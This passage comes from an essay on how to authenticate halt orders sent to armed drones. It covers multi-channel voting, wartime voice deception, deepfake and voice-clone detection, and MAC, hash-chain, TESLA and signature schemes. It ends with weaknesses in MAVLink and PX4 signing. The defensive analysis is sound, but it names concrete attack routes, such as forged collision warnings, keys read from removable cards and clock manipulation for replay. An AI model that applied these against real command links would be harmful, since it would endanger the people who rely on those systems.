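| Evening of a ceasefire | 950 | 100 | 5 | 99.5% | 5% |

The receiver works equally well in all three rows, and an order that passes its checks looks the same to the commander in each. But in the first hour of the offensive such an order is probably false, because the enemy has most to gain from a forgery then and tries most often. A false halt also does the owner the most harm in that hour, so the order is less likely to be genuine just when the commander needs more certainty to obey it. A commander who learned on quiet patrols that orders are nearly always genuine would be badly misled in that hour.

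Better checks can raise *p* enough to make the order worth obeying. If only 0.5% of forgeries passed, 2.5 would get through in the 1,000 hours of offensive, and *p* would rise to 10 ÷ 12.5, or 80%, which is the break-even point. Ignoring every order in the first hour is a poorer solution. It makes forgery pointless, so the enemy may stop, and then most of the orders the commander ignores will be genuine.

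An order's contents can also mislead the commander. Suppose the order reports a hospital on the target list. A missed halt might then do four times as much harm as a false one. That would lower the required probability to 20%, so the commander should obey even at 29%. An enemy who knows this will report a hospital in every forged order. The commander should therefore raise C_missed only for facts that someone can check independently, such as a hospital that also appears on the force's own maps.

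### Several channels and what they share

The two-of-three rule in the opening illustration showed that a drone can reduce both false halts and missed genuine orders by counting how many channels carry an order. Better channels make the differences between the rules much larger. An illustrative case has three independent channels, each with a 0.001 chance of a false halt and a 0.1 chance of missing a genuine order.

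If an order on any one of the three channels is enough to halt the drone, it misses a genuine order only when all three channels miss it, which has probability 0.1³ = 0.001. But any of the three can also cause a false halt, so the probability of a false halt is 1 − 0.999³, or about 0.003.

If all three channels must agree, a false halt requires three simultaneous failures, with probability 0.001³, or one in a billion. But a single silent channel blocks a genuine order, so the chance of a missed halt is 1 − 0.9³, or about 0.27.

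If two of three channels must agree to halt the weapon, a false halt requires at least two to give a false signal at the same time. There are three possible pairs, so the chance is about 3 × 0.001² = 0.000003. A halt is missed if at least two channels miss the order, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028.

Suppose instead that the three channels share a secret key, and that one tenth of each channel's 0.001 chance of a false halt comes from an enemy stealing that key. Suppose also that half of each channel's 0.1 chance of a missed halt comes from one powerful jammer that covers all three frequencies. Each channel's individual error rates are the same as before.

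| Rule | False halt, independent | False halt, shared key | Missed halt, independent | Missed halt, shared jammer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one suffices | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.05 |
| Two of three must agree | 0.000003 | 0.0001 | 0.028 | 0.058 |
| All three must agree | 0.000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.27 | 0.19 |

The shared key makes false halts about 34 times as likely under the two-of-three rule and 100,000 times as likely when all three must agree. With the shared key, the stricter rule gives almost no extra protection against false halts but misses more than three times as many genuine orders. The jammer makes missed halts 50 times as likely when any one channel suffices. A flaw in a chip that all three receivers share could let a false order through or block a real one. The drone also has only one component that counts the votes, however many radios feed it.

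Engineers call this a common-mode failure, and Scharre's example is the Fukushima nuclear plant. The plant had 13 backup generators behind 30-foot flood walls, and in 2011 a tsunami of more than 40 feet disabled 12 of them. If each generator had independently had a one-in-ten chance of failing, the chance of losing at least 12 would have been about one in 85 billion. But most of the generators stood on low ground behind the same wall, so one flood could disable them together. Before adding a third radio, a drone designer should check what could disable the first two at the same time.

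The same question applies to the whole force. Like Vignard, Scharre expects one software flaw to recur in every identical weapon, and argues that a military should therefore judge the risk by the damage they could all do together. People make mistakes too, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make the same one at the same moment. Scharre was mainly worried about weapons that attack the wrong targets and will not stop, but his argument works at least as well for false halts. One of his own examples is close to a false halt. When eight F-22 fighters crossed the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific, all their onboard computers shut down, although nobody had attacked them.

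Some designers might respond by removing the link altogether, despite the loss of control. Scharre calls this "a strange choice", because malicious software can still get in during maintenance. He is right about a weapon whose worst failure is a runaway attack. His objection is less clearly right for a weapon whose worst failure is stopping too early, though without the link its owner would still be unable to keep a ceasefire.

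### Between stopping and carrying on

A weapon can do less than attack without stopping altogether. Scharre lists three sets of rules for an unmanned vehicle that has lost contact with its operators. Under "fail-safe" rules, it strikes only targets that a person approved beforehand and defends itself only by non-lethal means such as jamming. Under "fail-dangerous" rules, it may also use limited lethal force in self-defence. Under "fail-deadly" rules, it may attack new targets that nobody has approved. His "fail-safe" weapon therefore goes on attacking, which could mislead a reader who expects the word to mean a stop. Adding some milder responses gives a ladder:

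| Response to a lost link | What the enemy gains by jamming | What a missed halt still allows |
|---|---|---|
| Land, disarm or fly home | The attack ends | Nothing |
| Hold fire but keep flying | The attack pauses | No strikes, but armed drones stay overhead |
| Defend only | The attack pauses | Shots at anything that seems to threaten the drone |
| Strike only targets already approved | No new targets | The approved strikes |
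| Carry on as before | Nothing | The whole attack |

Holding fire is most useful when an order is doubtful, because it gives the commander time to check. In the earlier example of the offensive's first hour, *p* is 29%. Suppose a false halt carries a loss of 80, a missed halt 20, and a pause long enough to learn the truth 10. Obeying the order has an expected loss of 57 and ignoring it about 6, so the drones should carry on. If the force's own maps do show a hospital and a missed halt would carry a loss of 320, the expected loss from ignoring the order rises to 91, and pausing, at 10, is by far the best choice.

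An enemy can exploit pauses as well. Eight forged orders, each causing one pause, would inflict a loss of 80 units on the owner, as much as a complete false halt. A drone should therefore allow only a few pauses before it requires stronger proof. The length of a pause also depends on the weapon. The Harpy, a single-use munition that searches for radars, can stay in the air for more than two and a half hours, but it cannot return to base, so a long enough pause wastes it. A reusable drone can hold fire until its fuel runs low and then return.

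Even defend-only rules are risky around a ceasefire. Someone who wants the fighting to resume could fly an aircraft close to a drone that has lost its link, provoke a shot, and blame the drone's owner for breaking the truce. Holding fire is safer then, even though the owner may lose some drones.

Designers can also combine the responses in sequence. For example, each of the 250 drones might react to a lost link by striking only approved targets for ten minutes, then circling with its weapons off for twenty, then flying home if its navigation still works. An enemy would have to jam for ten minutes to suspend the attack and for half an hour to end it. If the jamming blocked a genuine halt order, the order would take effect ten minutes late at worst. On the evening of a ceasefire, the owner could set the first stage to zero, so that jamming would only make the drones stop attacking, as their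 government had already promised.

Crews should load these settings by cable before take-off where possible. If the drone accepts new settings by radio, an enemy who can forge the message could set the first stage to zero during the offensive, or stretch it to several hours on the night of the ceasefire.

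## Recognising a false order given by voice or message

An enemy who cannot forge the data a drone accepts may still fool the people who send it. If a duty officer mistakes a caller for the general and recalls the 250 drones, the radio messages will be genuine and pass every electronic check. The RAF used this kind of deception against German pilots in the Second World War, and some of the people involved later described it in detail.

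### Operation Corona

In 1943, controllers on the ground guided German night fighters towards British bombers by voice radio. The RAF had been jamming these instructions with noise since December 1942. On the night of 22 October 1943, during a raid on Kassel, it also began Operation Corona, in which German speakers in England posed as the controllers and gave the pilots false orders.

The speakers worked at Kingsdown, an RAF listening station in Kent. When they heard a German controller come on the air, they passed the frequency to engineers at the powerful Rugby transmitter, who had less than two minutes to tune to it. The engineers first transmitted with just enough power for a checking station to confirm the frequency, then raised the power when the speakers were ready. According to Rugby Radio Station's *Top Secret*, the signal was strong enough for pilots to think that it came from their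 own controllers.

Peggy West, in *RAF Bomber Command, “Y” Service (B.26 Group)*, recalled that she and her fellow operators at Kingsdown warned of fog that did not exist, so that pilots would land, and gave orders that contradicted the real ones. They also read poetry and relayed Hitler's speeches to annoy and distract.

American forces use "intrusion" for any deliberate insertion of signals into an opponent's channel to deceive or confuse its operators, and "imitative deception" for the narrower practice of copying the opponent's own transmissions. The poetry was intrusion, and the fog warnings were imitative deception. An intruder can do damage even if nobody believes the message. The War Illustrated's *Now It Can Be Told!* (1946) relates that during the Kassel raid a furious German controller told his pilots to "beware of another voice". The British impostor, known as the ghost, told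 the pilots to ignore the Englishman who was trying to confuse them. When the German lost his temper, the ghost announced that the Englishman was now swearing, and the controller shouted back that he was the one swearing. The ghost could have said that too, so a pilot who heard both voices had reason to doubt even the genuine orders.

The Germans tried several ways of telling their own controllers from the false ones, including using women as controllers. By West's account, they had shot down a Lancaster bomber carrying a German-speaking jamming operator and assumed that the false orders came from such aircraft. They reasoned correctly that the RAF would not send women over Germany. But the false controllers were in Kent, and the RAF had expected the change and had women ready. One pair of rival controllers ended up laughing with each other and had to shut down.

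The pilots also began to challenge the voices with a recognition code. *Bletchley Park and the RAF Y Service* (Bonsall, 2008) describes the British response from inside the codebreaking centre. The RAF's radio countermeasures group asked how likely a ghost was to give the right reply to a challenge. The codebreakers estimated 60% and sent their solutions of the code to Kingsdown.

German controllers also directed fighters with music. A forces radio station played waltzes to send them to Munich and jazz to send them to Berlin. The RAF jammed the station, according to O'Dell's *To What Extent Did Royal Air Force Employment of Electronic Warfare Contribute*, a study in the RAF's journal.

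### What the deception achieved

Corona's effect on bomber losses is hard to isolate. The War Illustrated, drawing on Air Ministry material, described chaos in the German defences before the Kassel raid was over. Yet the RAF lost 45 aircraft in 645 sorties that night, or 7.0%. According to RAF studies cited by O'Dell, a bomber force became ineffective at a loss rate of 7%.

The clearest success came on 17 November, when 83 bombers attacked Ludwigshafen. Misleading instructions from England made most of the German fighters land early, and the RAF lost one Lancaster. The next night, German fighters successfully engaged the 395 aircraft sent to Mannheim and Ludwigshafen, according to Back to Normandy. By then the RAF was using Corona on every raid. On 20 January 1944, false radio instructions, two diversionary attacks and an indirect route failed to confuse Berlin's defenders.

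Average losses over Germany rose from 4.1% in November to 6.3% in January. O'Dell attributes the rise to new German radar and to equipment that homed on the bombers' own transmissions. Losses might have been higher without Corona, but it operated alongside jamming, diversions and bad weather, and the figures don't separate their effects. Bonsall did not remember the deception having much identifiable effect, because the night fighters were already so confused.

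Designers should still take the Ludwigshafen raid seriously, because an enemy who can only occasionally cause a false halt may cause one on the first morning of an offensive.

British operators had used a simpler trick earlier in the war. When a German pilot asked his station for a bearing, they sent a false one before the station could reply. In *Bluff That Worked*, a newspaper report from November 1945, an Air Commodore Morris recalled hearing German aircraft over London being told they were over Peterborough. The pilots were probably less suspicious of the answer because they had asked for it.

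Germany had less success with a deception of its own. When it moved most of its bombers to the Russian front, it tried to hide the move by transmitting fake radio traffic in the west. Some of the fakes were crude, with one ground station pretending to be several aircraft in flight. Bonsall's colleagues also recognised the better ones, because each bomber group's signals officers applied the standard radio procedures in slightly different ways. Such habits are harder to copy than a password. The analysts could compare the fakes with months of recorded traffic, but a commander with two minutes to judge an order needs material for comparison prepared in advance.

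### Hiroo Onoda and the genuine order that looked false

Someone who has learned to suspect forgeries may also reject genuine messages. Hiroo Onoda, a Japanese second lieutenant, went on fighting on the Philippine island of Lubang for nearly 29 years after Japan surrendered in 1945. He and three companions found leaflets announcing the end of the war and took them for an enemy trick. One companion surrendered in 1950. In 1952 aircraft dropped letters and photographs from the men's families, but the remaining three dismissed these too. Onoda's last two companions died in shootouts in 1954 and 1972. In February 1974 Norio Suzuki, a young Japanese traveller, found Onoda, who still refused to surrender without an order from a superior. The Japanese government located his former commander, Yoshimi Taniguchi, who flew to Lubang in March and read him the order in person.

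Onoda's suspicion was reasonable at first. An enemy trying to end resistance would drop leaflets whether or not the war was over, so the leaflets were weak evidence that it was. Suppose he thought there was a 5% chance that the war had ended, and that a leaflet was twice as likely to appear if it had. Finding one should have raised the chance only to about 10%. A visit from his own commander might be a thousand times as likely if the war had ended, which would raise the same 5% to 98%.

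The same enemy could have printed every leaflet, so more of them would not have helped much. The family photographs were better evidence, though an enemy might have obtained those too. Onoda's greater mistake was explaining away each new piece of evidence for decades without asking what a genuine notice would look like. Masashi Itō, a Japanese sergeant on Guam, also found leaflets and stayed hidden for sixteen years. He surrendered in 1960, after woodsmen captured his last companion.

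Taniguchi's visit convinced Onoda, but a halt mechanism should not depend on one person surviving. If Taniguchi had died in 1973, Japan would have had to find someone else Onoda would believe. Drone units need a list of successors who can give a halt order, and a way to recognise them after losing contact with headquarters. They should also agree beforehand on evidence of a ceasefire that doesn't come from the suspect channel, such as a visit by an officer they know.

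### Challenges, expiring codes and calling back

Stations usually protect against impostors with challenge and reply. Both stations hold the same secret table. The receiver of an order reads out a challenge from the table, and the sender must give the matching reply. Using a new challenge each time also protects against recordings, because an earlier reply will almost certainly be wrong.

How much repeated challenges help depends on how the enemy has broken the table. If Bonsall's figure of 60% were the share of entries a ghost knew, three challenges in a row would cut his chance of passing to 0.6³, or 22%. But if it were the codebreakers' chance of solving that night's whole table, a ghost who could answer one challenge could answer them all, so his chance would stay at 60%. Repeated challenges would also block more genuine orders, as requiring three channels to agree does.

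Challenges suit a conversation between two stations better than a broadcast. The German controllers often gave a running commentary to many fighters at once, and they could hardly have answered a challenge from each pilot. A sender can instead attach a code from the table to the order itself. Pilots can then check it without transmitting, although an enemy who hears the code may repeat it while it remains valid. (Cryptographic checks now do this job better for data.)

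People under pressure also skip the challenge, accept a reply that is nearly right, or reuse an entry because it is easy to find. An impostor who is challenged can also put the same question to a genuine station and repeat its answer to the first station. A sound procedure therefore specifies who may challenge whom and ties each reply to the order in question.

Tables that expire limit the damage when an enemy steals or solves one. In February 1943 the German air force replaced most of its aircraft codes with code books that had an extra layer of encipherment, which changed daily. Bonsall's section needed some days to master the new system. After that, the British could read the messages despite the daily change, partly because German weather aircraft sent predictable messages every morning, which helped the codebreakers solve that day's code. A force that uses expiring tables should therefore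 also ban routine messages that would help an enemy solve the current one.

Expiry can also cause a unit to miss a genuine halt order. A unit that has been cut off for a week may hold only old tables, and two stations may switch tables at slightly different times. Onoda could not have used a table from 1945 to check an order in 1974. Units may need a sealed emergency table that lasts much longer. They would use it only for a halt and protect it more carefully than the daily tables.

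To avoid the impostor's channel, the duty officer ends the call and contacts headquarters on a number or line the unit already has, never one the caller supplies. Calling back works well if somebody answers quickly and the enemy does not control the second channel. In the opening example, the commander has only two minutes, and headquarters may be busy or out of reach.

Silence on the second channel is weak evidence that the order is false. Suppose, for illustration, that headquarters fails to answer within two minutes 50% of the time when the order is genuine, and 90% of the time when it is false, because the enemy is also blocking the line. In the earlier example of an offensive's first hour, an order that passed the receiver's checks had a 29% chance of being genuine. An unanswered call lowers that to 18%. On the evening of a ceasefire, it lowers the chance only from 99.5% to 99.1%, so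 the commander should still obey. Because treating every unconfirmed order as false would be right in the offensive but wrong at the ceasefire, commanders should decide in advance how to treat an unanswered call in each phase.

### The fabricated Zelensky video

On 16 March 2022, three weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion began, a fabricated video about a minute long appeared to show President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms. Hackers placed it on a Ukrainian news website (Michigan Public, 2022), and it spread on social media. Snopes' *Bad Deepfake of Zelenskyy Shared on Ukraine News Site in Reported Hack* (2022) reports that a summary also ran in the news ticker of the television channel Ukraine 24.

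The fake was poor. Zelensky's figure hardly moved and the voice was not his usual one, according to Wired's *A Zelensky Deepfake Was Quickly Defeated. The Next One Might Not Be* (2022). Hetzner and Kahn (2022) wrote in Fortune that it fooled nobody. Ukraine was also prepared, as a government communications centre had warned on 2 March that the enemy might be preparing such a video. Zelensky denied the fake in a video of his own minutes after the television station posted about the hack, according to a Wired passage quoted by Mind Matters (2022). The National Guard issued its own warning on Twitter, 13News Now reported, and the large platforms removed copies.

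Other forces can learn more from Ukraine's preparation than from its luck in facing a bad forgery. Even a better fake would have reached an audience that expected one, and Zelensky could still have replied within minutes. It would have been more dangerous if he had been on an aircraft without a communications link, or if the attackers had first cut off his usual channels. Soldiers also had good reason to distrust a surrender order on a news site, because their orders normally come through commanders. A force can make it an explicit rule that no public broadcast counts as a halt order by itself.

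That rule must still allow for a real ceasefire. A president who announces one on television should send the halt order through the chain of command at the same time, or units will have to decide whether to obey a broadcast that their own officers haven't confirmed. A faction that wants the war to continue can also call the genuine announcement a fake.

### How well people recognise cloned voices

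Voice-cloning software learns to imitate a person from recordings, so an impostor no longer needs to be a good mimic. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio in messages on the app Signal. According to a State Department cable, the impostor contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress, and left voicemails for at least two people. American officials said the attempts failed. The targets were outside Rubio's department, so its internal procedures could not protect them.

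People's ability to recognise a cloned voice varies widely with the software and the test. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) reports an experiment by Barrington and colleagues in which people took a clone and the real speaker for the same person about 80% of the time. When asked whether a voice was AI-generated, they were right about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), a study with 1,768 participants, median accuracy was about 67%, and 72% among people who rated themselves experts in computing. In *What I See is What I Hear* (2026), an in-person study by Pasternak, Jadhav and colleagues, hearing participants were 90.3% accurate on clips in which only the sound was fake, while deaf participants were 41.2% accurate.

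Knowing the speaker may not help a listener detect a cloned voice. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) cites an experiment in which participants detected a voice clone of a professor they knew in only 37% of cases. The lowest accuracy it reports from earlier work is 16%, for recordings that mix real and fake speech. An enemy could use such mixing to change a single phrase in a genuine order. Training improved detection in some studies, but a computing education did not.

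Most of these tests used short clips without context, as *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) points out. A duty officer hears an order in a situation that makes it more or less plausible, and a military radio may hide flaws in a cloned voice. The officer may also be tired and not expecting a fake, so accuracy could well be lower in the field than in the laboratory.

The earlier example shows that a familiar voice should count for little. Suppose an order in the first hour of the offensive has passed the receiver's checks, and the commander thinks the speaker's voice is real. The table simplifies by applying each accuracy figure equally to real and cloned voices.

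| Listener's accuracy | Chance that the order is genuine | Chance needed to obey |
|---|---|---|
| No voice check | 29% | 80% |
| 60% | 38% | 80% |
| 67% | 45% | 80% |
| 90.3% | 79% | 80% |

Even the best of these listeners would fall just short, so an order given in a convincing voice still needs a challenge or a call back.

A fake-sounding voice is equally weak evidence that an order is false. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, participants misjudged real recordings more often than they misjudged most categories of fake. A commander with 67% accuracy who rejected every order that sounded artificial would reject a third of the genuine ones. On the evening of the ceasefire, an order that passes the receiver's checks but sounds fake to this commander is still about 99% likely to be genuine, so the commander should obey it.

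## Authenticating a halt order

A drone can check a halt order sent by radio only by running calculations on the bits it receives. It cannot recognise a colleague's habits or call headquarters back, as a person might. Its designers therefore need a calculation that accepts orders from the rightful commander and rejects an enemy's. They can start with a secret code word and add a defence against each attack that still works.

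### From a code word to an order that expires

Suppose every drone stores the same long random word and halts on receiving it. Like one of Frankel's destruct codes, the word is too long to guess, but an enemy can steal it or record it the first time the owner sends it.

A message authentication code (MAC) keeps the secret off the air. The commander and the drone share a secret key, *k*. The sender puts the key and the order, *m*, through a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed number of bits and that nobody can feasibly run backwards. The first *t* bits of the result form a tag, which travels with the order:

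tag = first *t* bits of H(*k*, *m*)

The drone repeats the calculation and obeys only if its result matches the tag it received. An eavesdropper who records the order and its tag cannot work out the key from them. The eavesdropper also cannot change "drones 1 to 50, return" into "all drones, land", because any change to the order changes the correct tag in a way that is unpredictable without the key.

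Engineers usually hash twice, using a construction called HMAC that computes H(*k*₁, H(*k*₂, *m*)), where *k*₁ and *k*₂ come from *k*. With some common hash functions, anyone who knows the full hash of a key and a message can compute the hash for a longer message without knowing the key. The second hash prevents this.

An enemy without the key has to guess the *t*-bit tag. As with Frankel's codes, the probability of success in *n* tries is about *n*/2ᵗ. At 100 tries a second for an hour, *n* is 360,000. The table compares tag lengths, with transmission times based on the 160 bits per second of Frankel's satellite link.

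| Tag length | Time to send | Chance of a forgery in the hour |
|---|---|---|
| 16 bits | 0.1 s | over 99% |
| 32 bits | 0.2 s | 1 in 12,000 |
| 48 bits | 0.3 s | 1 in 800 million |
| 64 bits | 0.4 s | 1 in 50 trillion |

A link this slow could not carry 100 tries a second, so these figures overstate the enemy's chances. Even so, adding a tenth of a second to the transmission makes guessing tens of thousands of times harder.

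A MAC alone does not prevent replay, because a recorded order still matches its recorded tag. The sender therefore numbers the orders and includes each order's number when calculating its tag. Each drone stores the highest number it has accepted and rejects any order whose number isn't higher. A new drone has no stored number and would accept any recorded order, so the crew should load the current number before take-off. The drone must also retain the number when it loses power.

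An enemy can still get past the counter by blocking a genuine order and replaying it later. Suppose headquarters sends halt order 18 at 6.40, and the enemy jams the drones while recording the order elsewhere. At 6.50 headquarters discovers a mistake and cancels the order. The enemy jams that message too, and at 7.30 transmits the recording. The drones halt because the recording's tag is correct and 18 is higher than any number they have accepted.

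An expiry time, which the tag also protects, stops this. If order 18 expired at 6.45, the recording is useless at 7.30. A drone that is out of contact for ten minutes would miss an order with a short expiry, so headquarters should send a fresh copy, with a new number and expiry, every minute for as long as it wants the halt. On the evening of a ceasefire, the expiry can be days away, because the government wants the order to take effect whenever it arrives.

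### Clocks that an enemy can set

Many drones take the time from navigation satellites, whose civilian signals an enemy can imitate. If the enemy sets a drone's clock back to 6.42, the withheld order becomes valid again. Setting the clock an hour forward makes every genuine order look expired, which causes a missed halt. The enemy can do either without breaking the MAC.

A drone can keep time well enough by itself on a short flight. For example, a quartz clock with an error of 20 parts per million drifts by 1.7 seconds a day, or 0.4 seconds in a six-hour flight. If the crew set the clock by cable before take-off, the drone can safely ignore any satellite correction of more than a second. The same clock would take about 35 days to drift by a minute, so keeping time is difficult mainly for weapons deployed for weeks, such as sea mines.

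A weapon that waits that long can check freshness without a clock by transmitting a random number and accepting only an order whose tag covers that number, a digital version of the radio operator's challenge and reply. This requires a link in both directions, and the weapon's transmission may reveal its position. A cruder method suits drones better, in which the crew load a new mission number before each flight and every order must carry it. The drone then rejects recordings from earlier flights whatever its clock shows, and needs the clock only to detect orders that the enemy holds back and releases later in the same flight.

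### What a captured drone gives away

Anyone who can check a MAC can also make one, because both tasks use the same key. If the whole force shares a key, an enemy who extracts it from one wreck can halt all 250 drones in the air. Suppose, as an illustration, that each drone has a 1% chance of falling into enemy hands with its key still readable. The chance that at least one does so is:

1 − 0.99²⁵⁰ ≈ 92%

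Chips that erase their keys when opened might cut the 1% to 0.1%, but the result would still be 22% for a single day's flying. A designer should therefore assume that the enemy will get the key.

If each drone has its own key, capturing one compromises only that drone. But headquarters must then send a separate tag to each of the others, and sending 250 tags of 64 bits takes 100 seconds at 160 bits per second.

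Digital signatures avoid the problem by using two linked keys. Headquarters keeps a private key, which makes signatures, and every drone carries the matching public key, which can only check them. An enemy who takes a drone apart can use its key to recognise a genuine order but not to produce one. A signature based on elliptic curves, the usual compact kind, has 512 bits and takes 3.2 seconds to send. One signature serves the whole force and, like a tag, covers the order's number and expiry.

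### A halt order made from a hash

A simpler method needs only a hash function. Headquarters picks a random 128-bit secret, *x*, computes *y* = H(*x*), and loads *y* into every drone. The halt order is *x*. A drone hashes whatever it receives and halts if the result is *y*. Sending *x* takes 0.8 seconds. Unlike the code word, *x* is never stored on the drone, so an enemy who captures one learns only *y* and cannot feasibly compute *x* from it.

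A single secret works only once. The computer scientist Leslie Lamport published a way round this in 1981, for passwords that people send over insecure lines. Headquarters starts with a random *x*₀ and hashes repeatedly:

*x*₁ = H(*x*₀), *x*₂ = H(*x*₁), … , *x*₁₀₀ = H(*x*₉₉)

The drones store *x*₁₀₀. The first halt order is *x*₉₉, the next is *x*₉₈, and so on. Each drone replaces its stored value after every order. Overhearing *x*₉₉ does not help an enemy find *x*₉₈, because that would mean running the hash backwards. A drone that missed *x*₉₉ can still check *x*₉₈ by hashing it twice.

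These secrets do not expire, so an enemy could withhold one and deliver it later. Headquarters can prevent that by assigning each link of the chain to a period of, say, five minutes, and having drones accept each link only in its own period. A month then needs 8,640 links, most of which are never used. This scheme again depends on the drone's clock. Once headquarters has released one link, anybody can hash it to get the links for all earlier periods. An enemy who can set back the clock of a drone that missed the order can then use those links to halt it.

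A secret of this kind also means only one thing. Headquarters needs separate chains for "hold fire" and "land", and more chains again if it wants to halt one squadron and leave the rest. TESLA, a protocol that Adrian Perrig and colleagues published in 2000, uses a hash chain to authenticate broadcasts with any content:

1. Headquarters sends the order with a MAC, using a key from the chain that it has not yet released.
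2. The drones store the order, which they cannot check yet.
3. A few seconds later, headquarters broadcasts the key.
4. The drones hash the key to confirm that it belongs to the chain, then use it to check the MAC.

Once a key is released, anyone can use it to forge a MAC, so the drones must reject any order that uses the key but arrives after its release. This check again depends on their clocks. If the enemy jams the key's transmission, a drone can compute the key from any later one in the chain, but it will halt later.

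The table compares the methods at 160 bits per second, a plausible speed for a link that must work through jamming. The times don't include sending the text of the order. ML-DSA-44 is a signature standard designed to resist quantum computers.

| What headquarters sends | Size | Time | What a captured drone lets the enemy do |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC tag, one key for the force | 64 bits | 0.4 s | Halt the whole force |
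| 250 MAC tags, one key per drone | 16,000 bits | 100 s | Halt that drone |
| Secret input of a hash | 128 bits | 0.8 s | Nothing new |
| TESLA tag and key | 192 bits | 1.2 s plus the wait | Nothing new |
| Elliptic-curve signature | 512 bits | 3.2 s | Nothing new |
| ML-DSA-44 signature | 2,420 bytes | 121 s | Nothing new |

Sending an ML-DSA-44 signature during flight would take the commander's whole two minutes, and a jammer would have all that time to disrupt it. A designer can still use one by sending it early. Headquarters signs the stored hash value, *y*, with ML-DSA, and the crew load *y* and the signature by cable before take-off. The drone checks the signature on the ground, so in the air it needs only the secret, which takes 0.8 seconds to send.

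### MAVLink, and why operators leave signing off

MAVLink is an open protocol that many drones and ground stations use to exchange messages. Its second version can authenticate those messages. According to MAVLink's *Message Signing (Authentication)*, the sender adds 13 bytes to each message: a link number, a 48-bit timestamp and a 48-bit "signature". The signature is actually a message authentication code (MAC), consisting of the first 48 bits of a hash of the message and a 32-byte secret key shared by the ground station and the drone.

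The timestamp counts units of ten microseconds since the start of 2015, and the sender must increase it with every message. A receiver discards a message if its timestamp is lower than the last one from the same source, or more than a minute behind the receiver's own clock. An enemy who withholds an order therefore has at most a minute to deliver it, provided the receiver's clock is right.

In the earlier table, an enemy trying to guess a 48-bit tag has a 1 in 800 million chance of success, so guessing the tag is no practical threat. Guessing the key may be easier, because MAVLink lets an operator make the key from a typed phrase. An enemy with one recorded message can test likely phrases on a computer without sending the drone anything. A randomly generated key prevents this attack.

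The clock rules are weaker. A drone without its own clock uses satellite navigation time, when available, or its last saved timestamp, whichever is later. A false signal therefore cannot set the clock earlier than the saved time, but an enemy can use one to push the clock forward and make genuine orders look old. If the ground station receives the drone's replies, it adopts the later time and the two agree again. This correction is not possible when a halt order is sent as a one-way broadcast.

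The saved timestamp helps only if the drone saves it often. MAVLink recommends saving it at least once a minute, but PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot, saves it only when the crew load a key or shut the drone down properly. Most crews switch a drone off by pulling out the battery, so, as PX4's *MAVLink Message Signing* acknowledges, the timestamp usually falls back to the day when they last loaded the key. Until the drone gets the correct time, it may accept recordings made since that day as new. PX4 also stores the key on a removable memory card, where anyone who holds the card can read it. If the drones share a key, an enemy could take it from one crashed drone and use it to halt the rest.

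All this matters only if signing is on, and PX4 leaves it off by default. Even with the setting on, the drone accepts every message until the crew load a key. PX4 takes keys only through a USB cable, which keeps an enemy from changing a key by radio but means that someone must plug into every drone in the force. MAVLink's *C Message Signing (mavgen)* lists the code that developers must write if they build their own systems, including the parts that save the key and decide which unsigned messages to accept.

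PX4 added message signing late. According to quad-lab's *MAVLINK 2 메시지 서명*, a Korean tutorial from 2025, a proposal to add it had been waiting since 2021, and the developers thought encrypting the link was better. Encryption can also authenticate messages if it detects alterations, but it still requires a key on the drone, which an enemy could capture.

Operators probably have another reason to leave signing off. A drone whose key is corrupted ignores its own pilot, and a hobbyist or small unit loses more drones to mistakes than to forgers. MAVLink's documentation even suggests that a ground station might accept wrongly signed position reports to help find a lost aircraft. Forgery is a greater risk in war, and a force that trained with signing off may not discover its key problems until an offensive has begun.

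Even with signing on, PX4 accepts three kinds of unsigned message (radio status, air traffic reports and collision warnings) because the equipment that sends them may not support signing. If a drone turns back or lands in response to a collision warning, an enemy could halt it by forging a warning instead of a halt order. A designer should therefore check what each exempted message can make the drone do.

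### Keys in wartime

A correct signature shows which key signed an order, but not whether the person using the key was a rightful commander, a traitor or someone acting under threat. Requiring several people to agree reduces this danger, and Adi Shamir's 1979 method of secret sharing can split a code as Frankel wanted. Headquarters chooses a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the height of the secret, and gives each holder one point on the line. Any two points determine the line and therefore the secret, while a single point fits every possible secret equally well. A rule requiring three holders out of five can use a parabola, which takes three points to determine.

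With the earlier illustrative figures of a 1% chance of theft and a 90% chance of availability for each holder, requiring three of the five holders gives the enemy a 0.001% chance of obtaining the secret and the owner a 99.1% chance of using it. The 99.1% figure applies only if there is time to reach the holders. If each has only a 60% chance of answering within two minutes, the owner can send the order in time in 68% of cases. Any three holders can also block a halt by refusing, whereas if all five had to agree, one member of a faction that wanted the war to continue could block it.

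Secret sharing suits the hash method particularly well because whoever combines the pieces learns a secret that headquarters is about to broadcast anyway. Someone who assembled a private signing key could use it to forge more orders. For signatures, the holders can use a threshold scheme, in which they compute the signature jointly and nobody sees the complete key. The drone receives one ordinary signature, so the order takes no longer to send. Neither arrangement protects against an insider who generates the keys.

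Keys also need replacing, because some will leak. Reloading by cable is the safest way, but if each drone took two minutes, one crew would need more than 13 hours to reload 400. Headquarters can instead send a new public key by radio, signed with a separate root key that it keeps offline and uses for nothing else. An enemy who has stolen the old key will try to jam that message, because a drone that misses it still accepts orders signed with the stolen key and rejects those signed with the new one. If keys expire after each flight, a stolen key stops working even if the drone receives no message, but headquarters can no longer halt a weapon that stays out longer than its key lasts.

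If a drone locks out all codes after a few wrong tries, as Frankel's missile would have, an enemy can send wrong codes on purpose to stop it from accepting the right one. Long tags make this lockout unnecessary. An enemy who made 100 tries a second for 90 days against a 64-bit tag would have a 1 in 24 billion chance of success, so the receiver can ignore wrong attempts and keep listening.

Other safety features can lock out the owner in the same way. A drone that erases its secret keys when it senses tampering may become impossible to halt if a hard knock in the air triggers the sensor. Public keys and stored hash values avoid this because they contain nothing worth erasing. An insider can also exploit the counter by signing one order with the highest possible number, which makes the drones ignore every later order. Designers can prevent this by limiting how far the number may jump.

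### The 2026 cryptography results and long-lived weapons

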